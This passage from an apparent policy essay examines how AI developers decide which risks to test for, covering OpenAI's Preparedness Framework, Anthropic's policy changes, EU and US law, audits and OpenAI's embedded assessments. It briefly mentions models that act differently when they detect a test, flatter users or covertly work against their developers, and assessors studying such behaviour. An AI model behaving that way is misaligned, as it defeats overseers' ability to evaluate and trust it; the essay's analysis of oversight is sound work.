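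Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models. According to Fortune, he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that the company had updated the document. The exemption is reasonable for a model fine-tuned only to change its tone, but riskier for one fine-tuned on specialised biological data, because this training can bring out abilities that the original model didn't show.

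The exemption is also partly circular. OpenAI does cover small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant" gains, but a developer may not discover an unexpected gain unless it tests for one. Small gains can also add up. Suppose a model scores 50 on a test where 60 indicates danger, and each update adds 2 points. No single update looks important, but the fifth takes the model to 60. A developer would prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed, instead of with the previous version.

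OpenAI's governance framework partly addresses the problem. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model or has reason to think the risks have changed. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the full report that EU rules require. It skips the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under those rules, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month.

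The last exception lets developers skip assessing a model that is about to become outdated. But the planned release of its replacement can be delayed, as GPT-6.1 Astra's was. The older model then stays in use with an older assessment, and the developer may be too busy with the delayed model to return to it. Setting an expiry date for the exception would solve this with little effort.

Developers can also reuse results between related models. OpenAI says that in October 2026 it published its safety information on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it relied on part of the earlier assessment. Reuse works best when the new model is weaker than the old one and has the same tools and users. A developer that watches only for new models would miss changes in the conditions of use that can also make an old report stop applying, such as the release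 of the model's weights or the addition of a major feature.

### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Sometimes a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI says some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Better evidence might require a trial as long as Active Site's. A developer can avoid the wait by applying the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

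OpenAI did this with biology in 2025 and, according to Help Net Security, did it again when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse without having established that the model needed them.

Installing safeguards without testing becomes more attractive as safeguards get cheaper. In the worked example, safeguards cost $120 million, and skipping the test was better for society once the chance of danger passed 12.8%. If the developer could reuse existing protections and pay only $40 million, that threshold would fall to 3.4%. At $6 million, the safeguards would cost less than the $13 million test. The developer should then never run the test and should install the safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.2%. A company that has already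 built strong protections for one model therefore has good reason to apply them to the next without a long study.

This approach saves the developer resources, but the filters block some users' harmless requests. A developer that never finds out whether its models help novices make weapons also can't tell when it could safely relax the filters, and outsiders can't tell from a High rating whether the developer found a danger or only failed to rule one out.

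Precaution is also harder to sustain at the highest level. A developer that already has the safeguards can treat a model as High at modest cost. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework calls for a halt to development, which is a very expensive response to an uncertain result. With Astra, OpenAI tightened its controls, which limited the risk, but it still needed evidence and kept testing until it could confirm the rating.

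### Looking for unknown risks

All these methods start from a risk that someone has already identified. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also committed to looking for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. The main text of the 2025 version has no separate commitment to do this. It describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on the company's own research and outside experts. OpenAI also says it will review the tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

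In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and who is responsible. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices from all twelve frameworks. Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks, which SaferAI considered one of the most critical gaps.

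These scores measure what companies have written down. A developer may look for new dangers without saying so in its framework, or may describe a search and then do it badly. Low scores are still informative because outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it never promised to follow.

A search for unknown risks is hard to write into a framework because it has no natural end point. A developer can compare the score from a biology test with a threshold, but if testers spend two weeks looking for anything strange and find nothing, the model could be safe or they could have looked in the wrong places. The developer can still set a budget for the search. A search on the scale of the earlier red-teaming example would cost $160,000, less than a tenth of the first-year cost of the hypothetical manipulation test.

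Developers can do part of their search for risks after release or during limited internal use. During internal use, OpenAI found failures in its long-running model that its existing tests had missed. Watching real use costs little extra if the company already monitors its models, and people will try things that no tester would think of. But it is a poor way to discover a danger that does irreversible harm the first time it appears.

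## Competition, law and who decides the scope

A developer that assesses more risks pays for the tests, the safeguards and the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. In the worked example, the manipulation test was worth $35 million to society but left the company $15 million worse off. Competition adds to the problem because rivals benefit too. If an election scandal would bring restrictions on every AI company, a company that prevents the scandal also spares its rivals those restrictions, even though they paid nothing.

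Suppose five companies each sell a model that could cause such a scandal. If one company adds manipulation to its scope, it spends $20 million a year and saves each of the five, itself included, $10 million in expected restrictions and lost trust (all figures are invented). A company that acts alone therefore loses $10 million. If all five act, each spends $20 million and saves $50 million, for a net gain of $30 million. But a company that dropped out while the other four continued would gain $40 million, because it would benefit from their testing without spending anything. Each company therefore has a financial reason not to test, whatever the others do, even though all five would gain from a rule requiring all of them to test.

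A company that acts alone may also prevent less harm. If half the people its filter blocks take their requests to a rival with no filter, the filter prevents half as much harm at the same cost.

Amodei believes there is also a strong opposite force, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and the effect depends on outsiders being able to see the practice. A recruit may know that a company has invited outside evaluators, but is unlikely to know whether it tests for eight dangers or nine. Competition for a good reputation therefore probably encourages public commitments more than thorough testing.

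Companies could instead agree to assess the same dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement to delay products can look a lot like an agreement to restrict supply.

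### Two policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a clause for the case in which a competitor is less careful. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in a tracked category, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that domain. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it then has to meet three conditions:

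- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This is true for any single company, but the clause also ties OpenAI's standard to that of its least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 60% (invented figures). OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be the more protective of the two. The first condition might prevent this, since attackers would then have two weakly protected models to choose from. But OpenAI itself judges whether the added risk is meaningful, and each new unsafe model makes the next one seem to add less risk. The duty to announce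 the change is probably the best protection, because it at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

The clause affects only how OpenAI responds to a danger. OpenAI still looks for the same dangers after a rival's release, because it compares them with the tools of 2021. Competitors can also influence an ordinary release without the clause, since the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other things, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gave that risk.

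Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In his November essay, Amodei makes the related argument that a leading company can do more to move the others towards safer practices, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

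This exception is a problem because it covers the normal state of the industry. By Amodei's account, American developers are usually within a few months of one another, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. Developers are also most tempted to skip safeguards when the race is close, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most. In the new policy's favour, a promise that a company would break under pressure isn't worth much, and it is better for outsiders to know in advance that the company wouldn't keep it. Even without the old pledge, Anthropic later postponed pretraining its next model, but it chose the length of the delay itself.

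Both policies also reduce the value of testing. In the worked example, the manipulation test was worth running only if the developer acted on at least 27% of its alarms. A company that can cite a rival as a reason not to act may act on a smaller share.

### What the law requires everyone to assess

Under a legal minimum, no company in the five-company example can save $20 million by dropping out. The European Union has gone furthest in specifying which dangers the minimum covers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice describes one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign.

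Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, starting from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The developer lists possible dangers of each type, considers features such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and decides which ones count as systemic. SaferAI found that nearly all companies' own frameworks lacked a systematic search of this kind. But each developer makes its own selection, so two signatories may assess no risks in common beyond the required four.

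The code limits the work this wide scope creates by requiring less when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect new routes to harm or a higher risk from changes in the model's design or safeguards. The developer of such a model does not need independent outside evaluators, for example. The comparison works poorly in a domain such as manipulation, where a developer may have no benchmark that distinguishes two models.

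The code has already changed one company's list of risks. About a year after OpenAI stopped listing harmful manipulation, it restored the risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to serve as its public summary under the code. But harmful manipulation is not among the risks the company measures before release.

The framework is also narrower than OpenAI's recent practice in that its risk assessments apply only to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models when the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

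OpenAI wrote the same document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has a narrower scope. A risk counts as catastrophic under that law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to cause the harm by helping to make a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Manipulating voters isn't on that list, and a campaign that lasts months would be hard to describe as a single incident.

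*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, groups California's law with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. Such rules require developers to disclose how they handle risks, but leave them much more freedom to decide how thoroughly to test for those risks. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluations or set how extensive they should be.

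The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. These pledges cover alignment as well as misuse, but each company can still decide which capabilities to monitor. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

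### Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests

In June 2026 Amodei called for a law that would let the US government block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He said it was time to "go beyond transparency" (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). According to The Decoder, he wanted testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

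His November proposal would require tests for biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. The last category matters most for scope because officials could use it to add a danger without a new law. They could add manipulation only if they were willing to treat it as a national security threat, and a government that benefits from manipulation may find that difficult.

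InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and that developers would have to assess risks from training and internal use as well as from release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused.

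The proposal also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days (Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself) before a company could use a powerful new model to help build later ones. The company could still sell the model during that time if it had passed its tests. The wait would partly address the concern raised in AI Futures Notes that developers' internal AI may get far ahead of what the public has seen. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

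Some critics consider the proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that approving models one at a time can't work because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They think companies could carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

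Their argument applies to some domains more than others. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model finds software flaws, so a government test for cyberattacks would give officials useful information. A test for loss of control is much less reliable, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Officials could reduce the problem by treating an inconclusive result as a failure, but companies would then face more false alarms, each of which would block a release.

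Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. According to Common Dreams, he says the only bill its lobbyists have promoted is an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

A binding law also faces a likely veto from President Trump, who opposes one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports, to be easier to pass.

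### The burden on smaller firms

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules of this kind let established laboratories write the requirements and shut out newcomers, because those laboratories can afford large legal teams. He also thinks Amodei pays too little attention to how officials might misuse the power to block models.

Testing costs support part of this objection. Most of the cost of testing a new domain is fixed, so a small company pays nearly as much as a large one. If a full set of mandatory tests cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a company with $100 million in annual sales.

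Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of AI. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues looked at products such as recruitment software, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. It estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A single frontier test can cost far more. Active Site's trial, for example, cost $1.9 million.

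Legislators can protect small firms by exempting them. According to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic proposed alongside the June essay would apply only to developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical $20 million bill would be 4% of revenue. Most start-ups, including those that build products on other companies' models, would pay nothing.

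This exemption may not last. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it eventually wants to use thresholds based on what a model can do. A small company with a very capable model could then have to pay for the full set of tests, which is the burden the exemption was meant to remove. Exempting the company anyway would leave a dangerous model untested. Governments could avoid this choice by paying for some of the tests.

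In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that AI policy should avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage and avoid creating a regulator that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. These aims can conflict, because applying the same rules to every company protects a cautious one from less careful rivals but also raises the cost of competing with it.

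### Ways to share the cost

The cheapest way to share costs is for several companies to use the same test. If six developers split the hypothetical $1.5 million cost of creating the manipulation test, each would pay $250,000. Companies can also trade tests they already have. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, which OpenAI describes as the first exercise of its kind. Each company learned how its models did on tests it hadn't designed, but the models were already in use, so the exercise couldn't have prevented an unsafe release.

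The drawback of a common test is that all its users miss the same dangers. If six companies write separate tests, each with an independent 20% chance of overlooking a given danger, the chance that all six overlook it is less than 1 in 10,000. If they share one such test, the chance that all six overlook it is 20%. Companies could share the expensive parts, such as laboratories and threat models, and still write some of their own questions.

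When a government institute does the testing, taxpayers pay for something that mostly benefits the public. This removes the incentive problem for the test itself, although the company still has to pay for any safeguards. Public funding can also widen the scope of testing, as in the EU, where one contract covers harmful manipulation. A government can also grant the clearances needed to test models for nuclear risks. However, an institute without legal powers has to accept whatever time and models a company offers.

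Outside auditors could examine much more than individual models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors cover four categories of risk:

1. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks.
2. Unintended behaviour, such as errors or a model that pursues the wrong goal.
3. Information security, including theft of a model or of users' data.
4. "Emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm.

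These categories are broader than any of the five developers' lists. The fourth would cover the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

One proposal for auditing frontier AI describes four levels of assurance. The first, recommended for frontier AI generally, matches the best current practice. An auditor studies a particular system within a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and takes less on trust. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception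 by the company. Costs rise with each level, so an auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between breadth and depth.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. The paper also addresses the danger that auditors depend on the companies they audit. Its proposals include disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

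Without such rules, the company largely controls the scope of an assessment by setting its schedule. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra, narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### Who scopes OpenAI's embedded assessments

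An embedded assessor works inside the developer's offices and sees information that outside testers don't. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing in embedded evaluators. According to Amodei's essay, they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. NPR reports that the first partner is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that month to give evaluators the same "employee-like access".

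On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for its embedded assessment programme in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. According to OpenAI's post, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, each assessment starts from a scope that OpenAI and the assessor have agreed.

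| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, mostly talking to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
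| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying the inside of models | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers |

METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than that proposal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

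Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Employees matter for scope because, as with sycophancy, they may already have noticed a danger that nobody is testing for. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what it covers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

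OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The assessors have also kept some protection against a misleading result. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Transluce takes no fee, although OpenAI pays for the computing power.

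All four assessments concern the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them. None covers the misuse domains, and thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If the company had wrongly left election manipulation out of its framework, finding that error would be outside the scope of all four. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be, which would take at least part of the decision about what to assess away from the company.
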